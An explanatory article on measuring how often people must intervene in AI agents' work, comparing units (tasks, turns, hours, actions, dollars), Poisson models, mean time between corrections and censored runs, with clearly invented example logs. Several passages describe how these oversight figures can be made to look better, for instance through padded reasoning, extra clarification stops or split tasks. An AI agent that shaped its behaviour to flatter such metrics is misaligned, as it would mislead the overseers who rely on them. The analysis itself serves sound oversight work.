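# Exposure units and statistics for agent intervention rates

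## What an intervention rate measures

An intervention rate is the number of times people stepped in to stop, redirect or take over from an AI agent, divided by the amount of work the agent did. Companies that build or use agents track these rates to learn how much supervision an agent still needs, and a falling rate is a natural argument for supervising it less. Nearly all the difficulty in calculating a rate lies in deciding what counts as an intervention and how to measure the agent's work.

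Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools for acting, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and much of the public data on interventions comes from its coding agent, Claude Code. A user gives such an agent a task, which is a piece of work with a goal, such as repairing a login page that rejects valid passwords. The agent reads files, edits some of them, runs the tests and then stops to report. Each tool call is one action. A turn is all the work between the user's message and the agent's next stop, and a session is a series of turns between one user and one agent.

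Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and the average prompt led to around 10 actions, though some led to more than 100. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Its 229,000 prompts and 2 million actions average about 13 prompts per session and 9 actions per prompt. A task doesn't correspond to any one of these units, since a small repair may take one turn and a large one several sessions.

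### What counts as an intervention

An *intervention* is any act by which a person stops, redirects or takes over from a running agent. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds the conditions that the act is unplanned and that its effect is temporary, so the automated system later resumes. One of its examples is a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children passes. The first condition helps rule out routine approvals. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, and clicking yes is not an intervention because the pause is planned and the agent carries on as before. The second condition is too narrow for agents, since a person who ends a run for good has also intervened.

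A *required correction* is an intervention without which the task would have failed or done harm. Many interventions don't meet this definition. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by motive. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user was changing the requirements. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers named a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason for intervening, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% changes beyond what they had asked for. These reasons don't establish whether an intervention was required, since an overcomplicated solution, for example, may still work. Nobody observed what the agent would have done without the intervention, so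 a reviewer has to judge whether it was required.

Researchers count by quite different rules. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) has one event for each unbroken stretch in which the person takes the actions, so a takeover of twelve clicks is one intervention, and a typed instruction with no clicking would be none. In the *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), the event is a comment that sets off a new run of the agent on a pull request, the bundle of proposed code changes that a developer reviews before accepting it. *MatHarness* (2026), on an agent for computational materials science, splits the total in two:

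$$H = H_{\text{cap}} + H_{\text{run}}$$

$H_{\text{cap}}$ covers corrections that the researchers wrote into the agent's reusable instructions when they first came up, such as a rule protecting shared processors, and $H_{\text{run}}$ covers those that recur in each run. Including the one-off corrections in a long-run rate overstates the burden unless the agent keeps encountering new kinds of work.

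The intervention rate can depend more on the counting rule than on anything else. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let the turn finish and then pushed back with a correction, a rejection or a report that the result did not work. Counting both gives 50.2%, eleven times the first figure. These figures are inexact because a language model assigned the pushback labels and the data exclude sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. A counting rule has to specify whether an agent is still "running" while the user reads its report.

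Both rules are defensible, so an analyst who picks one after seeing the log can choose the one that gives the result they want. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore want engineers to define the event in advance and record it together with its exposure.

### Rates and proportions

*Exposure* is the amount of agent work during which an intervention could have occurred. Analysts measure it in tasks, hours, actions or money spent. The *intervention rate* is then

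$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{\text{number of interventions}}{\text{exposure}}$$

and the same division with only required corrections on top gives a rate of required corrections. The words "could have occurred" matter. If an agent ran overnight and nobody was in a position to step in, those hours are not exposure, and including them would make the agent look better than it is. Where exposure is missing altogether there is no rate to compute. Pan and colleagues make this point about registries of agent incidents, which help engineers look up similar cases but cannot yield failure rates, because nobody recorded how much work the agents did without incident.

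A *proportion* is the share of units, such as tasks or turns, with at least one event. It cannot exceed 100%, and a task with five corrections counts the same as a task with one, whereas a rate includes all five. Epidemiologists make the same distinction. Rothman (2002) separates risk, the proportion of people who fall ill, from the incidence rate, which divides new cases by time. Cochrane, whose handbook guides reviewers of medical trials, warns that treating counts as yes-or-no data is a common error. In its example, 35 people with epilepsy have 63 seizures in a year. That is a rate of 1.8 seizures per person per year, but 1.8 cannot be the proportion of people who had a seizure because it is more than 100%.

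Published figures for agents include both rates and proportions. Anthropic found that interventions per session among its own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, which is a rate. *Wink* (2026), which describes a tool that corrects misbehaving coding agents, also uses interventions per session, as an outcome in a live experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, which is a proportion. It doesn't show how many interventions those tasks needed, and it excludes failed tasks. Anthropic also found that new users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Here the rate and the proportion are the same, because an interruption ends the turn and so no turn can have two.

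The base of a proportion matters as much as the count. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who had worked with agents to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. Human intervention got the work moving again in 76.0% of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, and the agent recovered on its own in 23.0%. Because the 76.0% covers only tasks where a difficulty arose, it would overstate how often agents need help across all their work. It also doesn't mean that people did the work themselves, since they took over in only 0.7% of cases.

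Converting a rate into a proportion requires knowing how the events are distributed across the units. An average of 3.3 interventions per session could come from every session having three or four, or from two-thirds of sessions having none and the rest having about ten.

### The running example

The log below is invented, and so is every figure that follows from it.

| Agent A (invented log) | |
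|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 (800 short, 200 long) |
| Users | 20, with 50 tasks each |
| Agent operating time | 250 hours |
| Actions | 40,000 |
| Money spent | 2,000 dollars |
| Tasks with a required correction | 60, with one correction each |

The proportion of tasks with a required correction is 60/1,000, or 6%. The rate is also 0.06 required corrections per task, because no task needed more than one. If 20 of the 60 tasks had needed three corrections each and the other 40 had needed one each, the count would be 100 and the rate 0.10 per task, but the proportion would still be 6%. Over 250 agent-hours, the original 60 corrections give a rate of 0.24 per agent-hour.

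### Two models for the count

If Agent A did another thousand tasks of the same kind, the count would probably not be sixty again. A probability model describes how much such counts vary by chance alone.

The binomial model suits tasks that either need a correction or do not. It assumes $n$ tasks, each with the same probability $p$ of needing one, and no influence of one task on another. The probability that exactly $k$ tasks need a correction is

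$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

$p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of one pattern, such as corrections in the first $k$ tasks and none afterwards. The factor in front is the number of ways to place $k$ corrected tasks among $n$.

The Poisson model suits events that can fall anywhere in a stretch of exposure, and more than once. It assumes one common rate $\lambda$ per unit of exposure and independent events, so that a correction at ten o'clock makes another at five past neither more nor less likely. Over an exposure $t$, the probability of exactly $k$ events is

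$$P(K=k)=\frac{(\lambda t)^{k}\,e^{-\lambda t}}{k!}$$

The Poisson distribution is a limiting case of the binomial. If we divide the exposure into $n$ slices, each with probability $\lambda t/n$ of holding one event, the binomial formula becomes the Poisson formula as $n$ grows without limit. The mean count and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) both equal $\lambda t$, and an analyst can check this equality against a real log.

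For one user's 50 tasks in the invented log, the expected number of corrections is three under both the binomial model with $p = 0.06$ and the Poisson model with $\lambda = 0.06$ per task.

| Corrections in 50 tasks | Binomial | Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 22.6% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
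| 7 or more | 2.9% | 3.4% |

The columns agree closely because corrections are rare; they would not if half the tasks needed one. The table also shows how much chance affects a small log. Even if all 20 users had the same 6% correction rate, we would expect about one of them to see no corrections by chance alone. The Poisson formula works the same way for hours. At 0.24 corrections per agent-hour, ten agent-hours bring 2.4 corrections on average, with a 9% chance of none.

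Real agent work fits both assumptions poorly. Anthropic's rates differ between two groups of users, at 5% and 9%. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back on 74% of prompts in a cluster of work on web-page interfaces, compared with about 46% across all Claude Code sessions. The simple models are still the sensible place to start because they give a baseline for how much scatter chance alone would produce. Pan and colleagues expect the Poisson model and its relatives to apply to agents once someone collects field logs that measure exposure in task-hours or tool calls.

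An estimate such as 0.06 corrections per task can go wrong in four ways. First, the unit may be wrong. If users split their work into smaller tasks, the agent's rate per task falls even though it needs just as much help. Second, there may be too few corrections. If the estimate is based on three corrections instead of sixty, one more or one fewer changes it by a third. Third, the corrections may depend on one another. A single faulty configuration file might cause ten in a row, and sixty corrections that include such a run carry less information than sixty independent ones. Fourth, agents may be given different work, so an agent with mostly short tasks looks better than one with long tasks.

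## Counting per task, per hour, per action or per dollar

Two agents that need the same amount of help can have very different intervention rates per hour, per action or per dollar. In this invented example, Agents A and B did the same 1,000 tasks and each had 60 required corrections, but B worked faster, took fewer actions and cost more.

| Invented logs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
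| Required corrections | 60 | 60 |
| Agent operating time | 250 hours | 125 hours |
| Actions | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Money spent | 2,000 dollars | 3,000 dollars |
| Corrections per task | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Corrections per agent-hour | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Corrections per 1,000 actions | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Corrections per 1,000 dollars | 30 | 20 |

The agents tie per task, A looks better per hour and per action, and B looks better per dollar. Every one of these rates is correct. For any unit of exposure,

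$$\text{corrections per task} = \text{corrections per unit} \times \text{units per task}$$

Agent A needs 0.24 corrections per hour and takes 15 minutes per task. Agent B needs 0.48 corrections per hour and takes 7.5 minutes per task. Both need 0.06 corrections per task, so B's hourly rate is twice as high only because B works twice as fast. Besides how often an agent needs help, a rate per hour depends on how fast it works, a rate per action on how finely it divides its work, and a rate per dollar on what it costs.

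### Tasks, sessions and turns

The rate per task suits a decision about delegation because it gives the likelihood that a piece of work will need a correction. That likelihood is 6% for both agents, and speed and price do not affect it.

Tasks have no fixed size, which is their weakness as a unit. If users split each of Agent A's 200 long tasks into four smaller ones, the log would hold 1,600 tasks and the rate would fall from 0.06 to 0.0375. A team with a target for this rate could reach it by filing smaller tickets, or by cancelling tasks that were going badly before anyone recorded them. Fixing the definition of a task before the agent starts helps, as does tying it to something the team doesn't control, such as a customer's original request. Even then, comparing the agents' rates is fair only if their tasks are equally hard, as they are here because both agents did the same ones.

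Sessions are easier to count because the software records when each one starts and ends, and they suit a product team that wants to know how much of a user's attention a session takes. But users decide how much work to put into a session. If they interrupt one turn in 20, a session of 4 turns averages 0.2 interruptions and a session of 13 turns averages 0.65. Anthropic's study of expertise found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated price of the average session's work on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%. Per-session rates from the start and end of that period therefore cover different kinds of work.

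The rate of interruptions per turn depends on how people supervise, but also on how often the agent stops by itself. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question ends a turn, so if a developer made an agent ask "shall I go on?" halfway through every turn, there would be twice as many turns and the same number of interruptions would give half the rate. The user would be answering far more questions, but those answers wouldn't count as interventions because the agent had already stopped. Reports of interruptions per turn should therefore also give the number of questions.

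The rate per turn can also change when the mix of users changes. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. New users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users around 9%. If new users went from half of all turns to three-quarters, the overall rate would fall from 7% to 6% without anyone behaving differently.

### Why Anthropic's figures fell per session and rose per turn

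Anthropic's autonomy study found that interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among the company's own staff, but that experienced users interrupted a larger share of their turns than new users did.

One result follows Anthropic's employees from August to December 2025. The other covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and compares those with around 10 sessions to those with many more. Even within one group, interruptions per turn could rise while interruptions per session fall, because the per-session rate equals the per-turn rate multiplied by the number of turns per session. With invented numbers, a 20-turn session with interruptions on 5% of turns has 1 interruption on average, while an 8-turn session at 9% has 0.72.

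Changes in how users supervise the agent could also explain the increase with experience, even if the agent's reliability stayed the same. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, and so rarely needs to interrupt. With automatic approval on, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent mid-task. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also be taking on harder tasks.

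Longer turns could also explain some of the increase. In the expertise study, Anthropic found that a novice's prompt set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. If the experienced users were the experts and the new users were the novices, experienced users would interrupt 9 times in every 1,200 actions, or 7.5 per 1,000, and new users 5 times in every 500, or 10 per 1,000. The interruption rate, which rose by 80% per turn, would then have fallen by 25% per action. This is only an illustration, because one study groups people by how many sessions they have had and the other by how well they seem to know the task.

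The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 is somewhat better evidence that the agent improved. Over the same months, its success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled, which makes it less likely that staff had stopped checking. However, Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, and staff may have been giving it different work by December.

### Wall-clock hours and agent-hours

A *wall-clock hour* is an hour of elapsed time. An *agent-hour* is an hour of work by one agent, so two agents working in parallel for an hour make two agent-hours. The difference is large when an agent hands parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of the model working in parallel. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* describes a feature of Claude Code that plans a task, runs hundreds of subagents on it and verifies what they produce. If 200 subagents work in parallel for six minutes, they complete 20 agent-hours in 0.1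 wall-clock hours. One correction in that run is a rate of 0.05 per agent-hour, or 10 per wall-clock hour.

Wall-clock hours are the right unit for deciding how many supervisors to have on duty. Suppose a company runs five copies of Agent A at once and each correction takes a supervisor ten minutes. The 250 agent-hours then take 50 wall-clock hours, with 1.2 corrections and 12 minutes of supervision per hour. Five copies of Agent B finish in 25 hours, with 2.4 corrections and 24 minutes of supervision per hour. B needs twice as much supervision per hour but for half as long, so the total is ten hours of a supervisor's time with either agent. A manager needs the hourly figure to draw up a rota, but B's higher figure doesn't mean that it needs more help with the work.

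Elapsed time also includes waiting, since an agent may sit idle until the user replies or a slow set of tests finishes. Anthropic's autonomy study timed each turn from when Claude started working to when it stopped, which leaves out the time before the user's next message. Including that time would lower the hourly rate. If the unit is the agent-hour, adding subagents that repeat one another's work would also lower it.

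Speed alone can change the hourly rate. Anthropic's study mentions a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, the model and its capabilities stay the same. Only the model's writing speeds up, so a test suite takes as long to run as before. Suppose Agent A spent 150 of its 250 hours writing and the other 100 waiting for tools. In fast mode, the writing takes 60 hours and the total falls to 160. The same 60 corrections now give 0.375 per agent-hour instead of 0.24, and the mean time between corrections, which is the inverse of that rate, falls from 4.2 hours to 2.7. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the agent had become much less reliable.

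Logs can easily mix the two speeds. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code explains that users can switch the mode on or off while the agent is working, and that the change takes effect from the next turn. For developers who call the model directly, each response includes a field giving the speed, so they can calculate a separate rate for each. Logs can also mix speeds when a new model is introduced, even if nobody changes a setting. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the output speed of Opus 5.5 is more than 30% higher than that of Opus 5.

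### Actions

Rates per action help with decisions about permissions, such as whether an agent may delete files without asking, but the exposure has to be actions of the relevant type. Suppose that 500 of Agent A's 40,000 actions were deletions, and that 10 of its 60 corrections concerned them. The correction rate is then 2% for deletions and 0.15% for all actions. A manager who relied on the overall rate would underestimate the risk of unsupervised deletions by a factor of about 13. Averages over all actions mostly describe harmless ones. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls on its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

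The number of actions depends on how an agent packages its work. It can run five commands in five tool calls, or combine them in a script and run it in one call. Agent A takes 40 actions per task and B takes 20. If A's developer combined its calls in pairs, A's rate would rise from 1.5 to 3.0 per 1,000 actions and match B's. If the developer instead split every call in two, the rate would fall to 0.75. In both cases, the agent would still do the same things to the same files. When a decision is about a particular effect, it is safer to count that effect, such as files deleted or messages sent.

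Sampling by tool call also overrepresents deployments that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. Suppose 90 small deployments make 10 calls each and 10 coding deployments make 1,000 calls each. The coding agents are 10% of the deployments but make 92% of the calls. Anthropic lists this bias as a limitation of its study of agents on its API, which used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. The study found that software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of tool calls, which doesn't mean that half of all deployed agents write software.

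The sample's supervision figures have the same bias. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. If complex tasks take more calls, they count for more in Anthropic's overall figure of 73%, and the average across tasks would probably be higher. An analyst could correct for this by weighting each call by one divided by the number of calls in its task. That requires knowing which calls belong to the same task, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

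### Tokens and dollars

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and most providers charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Token counts help with planning computing capacity and comparing runs of one model under fixed settings. They are less sensitive than action counts to whether the agent uses one script or five commands, but they depend on how much the model writes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes an effort setting that customers can turn down to save tokens. Turning it up adds tokens, which lowers the rate of corrections per token unless corrections increase proportionally. Pages of unnecessary reasoning would lower the rate further and make the agent look better.

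Counting by tokens can rank the same agents in the opposite order from counting by dollars. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives the token use and dollar cost of three models on the same tests. The tests recorded no interventions, so the last two columns below assume that each model needed ten corrections.

| Model | Tokens (real) | Cost (real) | Per million tokens (invented) | Per 1,000 dollars (invented) |
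|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 million | 1,498 dollars | 0.21 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 million | 1,201 dollars | 0.11 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81 million | 859 dollars | 0.12 | 11.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 used the fewest tokens and cost the most, so it has the worst rate per token and the best rate per dollar.

The per-dollar rate is meant for budgeting. A company that budgets 10,000 dollars for Agent A should expect about 300 corrections and plan staff time for them. With B, it should expect about 200. But B has fewer corrections per dollar because the same budget covers only 3,333 tasks with B, compared with 5,000 with A. If each correction takes ten dollars of a supervisor's time, A costs 2.60 dollars per task including supervision, while B costs 3.60 despite its better per-dollar rate.

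Price changes make this rate hard to compare over time. Opus 5.5 costs 4 dollars per million tokens read and 20 per million written, compared with 5 and 25 for Opus 5 (Constantin, *Anthropic's cheaper Opus arrives weeks before its IPO*, The Next Web, 2026). If all of Agent A's costs fell by 20% while its work stayed the same, it would spend 1,600 dollars instead of 2,000, and its rate would rise from 30 to 37.5 corrections per 1,000 dollars.

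The actual change depends on which kinds of tokens the agent uses. Agents reread a lot of text from the provider's cache, and The Free Press Journal reports that the price of these cache reads fell by 60%. If cache reads made up half of Agent A's bill, its costs would fall to 1,200 dollars and its rate would reach 50. Anthropic estimates that typical workloads cost 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, partly because the new model works more efficiently.

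The cost of a task can also change while list prices stay the same. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* (2026), Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same base prices. If both models needed the same number of corrections per task, Opus 4.7 would need 23 to 29% fewer corrections per dollar.

Fast mode raises the hourly rate and lowers the per-dollar rate. On Opus 5.5 it doubles the price per token, so Agent A would spend 4,000 dollars instead of 2,000. Its rate would fall from 30 to 15 corrections per 1,000 dollars, while its hourly rate would rise from 0.24 to 0.375. When Anthropic introduced the mode for Opus 4.6, it cost up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. At six times the price, Agent A would have 5 corrections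 per 1,000 dollars.

An analyst can remove the effect of price changes by recording how many tokens of each kind an agent used and applying the same price list to every log, much as economists compare spending in constant prices. An agent that wastes tokens would still have a misleadingly low intervention rate per dollar.

### Testing whether a unit fits

Dividing by exposure assumes that corrections grow in proportion to it. If an agent needs most of its help in understanding the request, a task that runs for five hours may need no more corrections than one that takes one hour, and the hourly rate will mostly reflect how long the tasks are. A regression can check the assumption. Let $K_i$ be the number of corrections in task $i$ and $x_i$ its exposure, in hours for example. The model is

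$$\log E[K_i] = \alpha + \beta \log x_i$$

where $E[K_i]$ is the expected number of corrections. This is the same as $E[K_i] = e^{\alpha} x_i^{\beta}$, so doubling the exposure multiplies the expected corrections by $2^{\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$, corrections double as well, and $e^{\alpha}$ is a rate that applies to tasks of any length. If $\beta = 0.5$, they rise by only 41%. If $\beta = 0$, exposure in this unit makes no difference to the number of corrections. A value above 1 means that long tasks need more help than their length alone would predict.

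Analysts usually fit the model with Poisson regression, which finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most probable. Pan and colleagues use a Poisson model for self-driving cars in which expected events are proportional to miles driven, which fixes $\beta$ at 1. Statisticians call a term whose coefficient is fixed this way an *offset*. To test the unit, the analyst instead estimates $\beta$ and checks whether it is near 1.

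The invented log below is from a different agent than A and B. Its long tasks take ten times as many hours as its short ones but only four times as many actions.

| Invented log for the test | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,600 | 400 |
| Required corrections | 40 | 40 |
| Hours per task | 0.1 | 1 |
| Actions per task | 10 | 40 |
| Corrections per task | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Corrections per hour | 0.25 | 0.10 |
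| Corrections per 1,000 actions | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With only two groups, the regression reduces to a ratio of logarithms. Long tasks need four times as many corrections as short ones, so

$$\hat\beta_{\text{hours}} = \frac{\log 4}{\log 10} \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad \hat\beta_{\text{actions}} = \frac{\log 4}{\log 4} = 1$$

If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for hours runs from about 0.41 to 0.79, which rules out proportionality. A manager could cut this agent's hourly rate from 0.25 to 0.10 by giving it only the long tasks. Actions fit better, but with 80 corrections the interval is 0.68 to 1.32, too wide to establish whether corrections are proportional to actions.

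The test needs tasks that differ in exposure. Run on weekly totals, it would probably give a coefficient near 1 for every unit, because a week with twice as many similar tasks has about twice the hours, actions and corrections. The result can also mislead if long tasks are harder, because $\beta$ then includes the effect of difficulty. In addition, a correction often creates extra work, so some tasks are long because they needed correcting, which pushes $\beta$ upwards. Using a measure of size fixed in advance, such as an estimate of how long the task would take a person, avoids this last problem.

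A coefficient of 1 also doesn't make a unit suitable for comparing agents. Even if corrections were exactly proportional to hours within each agent's log, Agent B would still have twice Agent A's hourly rate while needing the same help with the same tasks. Comparing how much help the two agents need requires a unit that doesn't depend on either agent's speed, price or way of working, and in these logs only the task meets that requirement.

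## Mean time between required corrections

Tasks are the fairest unit for comparing agents, but a manager who wants to leave one agent working alone usually asks how long it will run before somebody has to step in. The *mean time between corrections* is the agent's operating hours divided by the number of required corrections in that time, or one divided by the hourly correction rate. Agent A had 60 required corrections in 250 hours, so its mean is 4.2 hours. With only 60 corrections, the true mean could easily be an hour lower or higher.

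### Failures and assists in industry

Engineers use the same calculation for machines. The *mean time between failures* (MTBF) is total operating time divided by the number of failures. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), on how the US Department of Defense tests equipment, describes this as the customary estimate, using the combined hours and failures of all the machines in a test. Roltsch (2024) notes that government and industry have used a test based on MTBF for 50 years.

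MTBF applies to repairable equipment. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of NIST's statistics handbook, defines a system as repairable if any action, including a change of settings, can restore it to satisfactory operation. For items that are replaced rather than repaired, such as batteries, engineers use the *mean time to failure*, which is the average life of an item that can fail only once. The two means are equal if every repair leaves the machine as good as new, because each gap between failures is then like the life of a new machine. An agent is repairable in this sense because it can continue the same task after a correction.

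The closest industrial precedent for counting corrections comes from chip factories. SEMI, the semiconductor equipment industry's association, first published its E10 standard in 1986. According to Pomorski, in *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification*, suppliers and buyers of chip-making machines use it to agree on performance requirements. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, gives the standard's definition of an *assist*. It is an unplanned interruption after which a human operator or a host computer gets the machine running again, without replacing any parts except specified consumables and without any further departure from the machine's specifications. Any other unplanned interruption is a failure. The *mean time between assists* is the interval divided by the number of assists, and it combines with MTBF to give the mean time between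 interrupts of either kind (MTBI):

$$\frac{1}{\text{MTBI}} = \frac{1}{\text{MTBA}} + \frac{1}{\text{MTBF}}$$

Weidman's definitions predate complete rewrites of the standard in 2012 and 2014. SEMI's public summary of the current edition lists mean time, cycles and work between failures, but not between assists.

Telling an agent which configuration file to use and letting it continue is much like an assist, while having to rewrite its standing instructions before it can continue is closer to a repair. If 45 of Agent A's 60 corrections were of the first kind and 15 of the second, the mean time between corrections would be 5.6 hours for the first kind and 16.7 hours for the second. The two rates sum to 0.24 per hour (0.18 + 0.06), which gives the combined mean of 4.2 hours. A supervisor on duty can handle the first kind, but the second needs a developer.

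The comparison is imperfect because an agent that has misunderstood its task usually keeps going, whereas a jammed machine stops and its operator knows that it needs help. The count of corrections for an agent therefore depends on somebody noticing the mistake.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The clock runs while the agent works, including while it waits for a tool such as a test suite. It stops when the agent is waiting for a person or when a person has taken over. If Agent A waited two hours for each of its 60 corrections, including those 120 hours would raise the mean from 4.2 hours to 6.2, and the agent would look more reliable because its supervisors were slow. Chip factories face the same choice when they time repairs. Weidman gives both mean time to repair, which leaves out maintenance delays, and mean time to restore, which includes them. A team that cares about delays can report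 the waiting time separately.

When agents run in parallel, the analyst adds up the hours each one runs. If five copies of Agent A run at once, their mean time between required corrections is still 4.2 agent-hours, but the supervisor has to step in every 50 minutes on average.

Adding hours in this way can produce a mean much longer than any single run. IEEE's *Mean Time Between Failures* gives the example of a component with an MTBF of 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years. A manufacturer could get that figure by running 1,000 components for 1,000 hours each and seeing ten failures, but the test would not show how components perform in their second year. Likewise, a thousand short agent runs don't show how often an agent would need correction later in a longer run.

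After a correction, the clock for the next gap starts when the agent resumes, whatever condition the agent is in. The National Research Council notes that "as bad as old" is often a more realistic assumption for a repaired system with many parts, because replacing one part hardly changes the rest. Military testing usually assumes that a repaired machine is as good as new. An agent that starts a new task in an empty conversation is arguably as good as new, but one that continues after a correction still has its earlier mistakes in the conversation, and perhaps in the files it has edited.

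The whole record should restart when the agent changes. Pan and colleagues treat a software or policy change as a repair, and warn that evidence about reliability is no longer valid when the model or its tools change. Suppose Agent A's developer replaced its model after 150 hours, and that 45 of the corrections came before the change and 15 in the 100 hours after it. The mean time between corrections would be 3.3 hours for the old version and 6.7 for the new one, so the pooled mean of 4.2 hours would not describe either version.

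### Runs that end without a correction

Of Agent A's 1,000 tasks, 940 ended without a correction. Statisticians call such runs *censored*, because observation stopped before the event occurred. Leaving them out and averaging only the gaps that ended in a correction can badly underestimate the mean time between corrections. Suppose the 60 corrections came, on average, 20 minutes into their tasks. Averaging those gaps gives 20 minutes, less than a tenth of the correct figure, because it counts only 20 hours of work and omits the other 230, in which the agent needed no help.

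The reason for dividing all the hours by the corrections becomes clear if we work out which rate makes the log most probable. The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a correction becomes necessary now, given that none has been needed so far. Assume that it has a constant value $\lambda$. A gap that ends in a correction after $t$ hours contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the likelihood, since the agent gets through $t$ hours and then needs help. A run that ends after $c$ hours without a correction contributes $e^{-\lambda c}$, since the agent only gets through the time. Multiplying these terms for $k$ corrections and a total of $T$ hours gives

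$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^{k} e^{-\lambda T}$$

The logarithm of this, $k\log\lambda - \lambda T$, is highest when $\lambda = k/T$. The estimated mean is therefore $m = T/k$, where $T$ includes the hours from both kinds of run.

Averaging only the completed gaps also hides improvement. If every run stops after $L$ hours at most and the hazard is constant, the expected length of the gaps that end in a correction is

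$$m - \frac{L}{e^{L/m}-1}$$

If runs last one hour and the true mean is 4.2 hours, averaging the time to first correction over only the runs that had one gives 29 minutes. It would still give 29 minutes if the agent were twice as reliable, with a true mean of 8.3 hours. However rare corrections are, those that occur within a one-hour run come about halfway through on average, so the figure mostly reflects the length of the runs.

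Including censored runs gives an accurate mean only if they ended for reasons unrelated to whether the agent was about to need correction. If users close the session when they see the agent going wrong, and the log records those runs as ending without a correction, the mean will be too long. The analyst should count such closures as interventions.

### From a mean to a probability

With a constant hazard, the chance of getting through $t$ hours without a correction is the Poisson probability of zero events:

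$$P(\text{no correction in } t) = e^{-t/m}$$

For Agent A, $m$ is 250/60 hours.

| Length of run | Chance of no correction (invented log) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 79% |
| 2.9 hours | 50% |
| 4.2 hours | 37% |
| 8 hours | 15% |

A typical correction-free run is shorter than the mean of 4.2 hours, because a minority of very long gaps raises the mean. Half of runs would need a correction within 2.9 hours, and only 37% would reach 4.2 hours without one. For a 95% chance of getting through eight hours without a correction, an agent would need a mean of about 156 hours.

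The 15-minute figure is close to what happened in the log, where tasks averaged 15 minutes and 94% needed no correction. The eight-hour figure is an extrapolation. Even if the 200 long tasks had taken up all 250 hours, they would have averaged only 75 minutes, so the log contains very little evidence about an agent's eighth hour. The extrapolation relies on the formula's assumption that the hazard stays constant, which may not be true of real agents. The National Research Council points out that only the exponential distribution, which a constant hazard produces, lets an engineer calculate the chance of completing a mission from the mean alone. With other distributions, two systems can have the same mean but different chances of lasting eight hours.

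### When a correction was really required

Knowing roughly how often agents fix their own mistakes makes it easier to judge whether a correction was required. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when nobody steps in. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 operated a desktop computer in 986 of them, and an agent using GPT-5 worked on websites in the other 273. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed the airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

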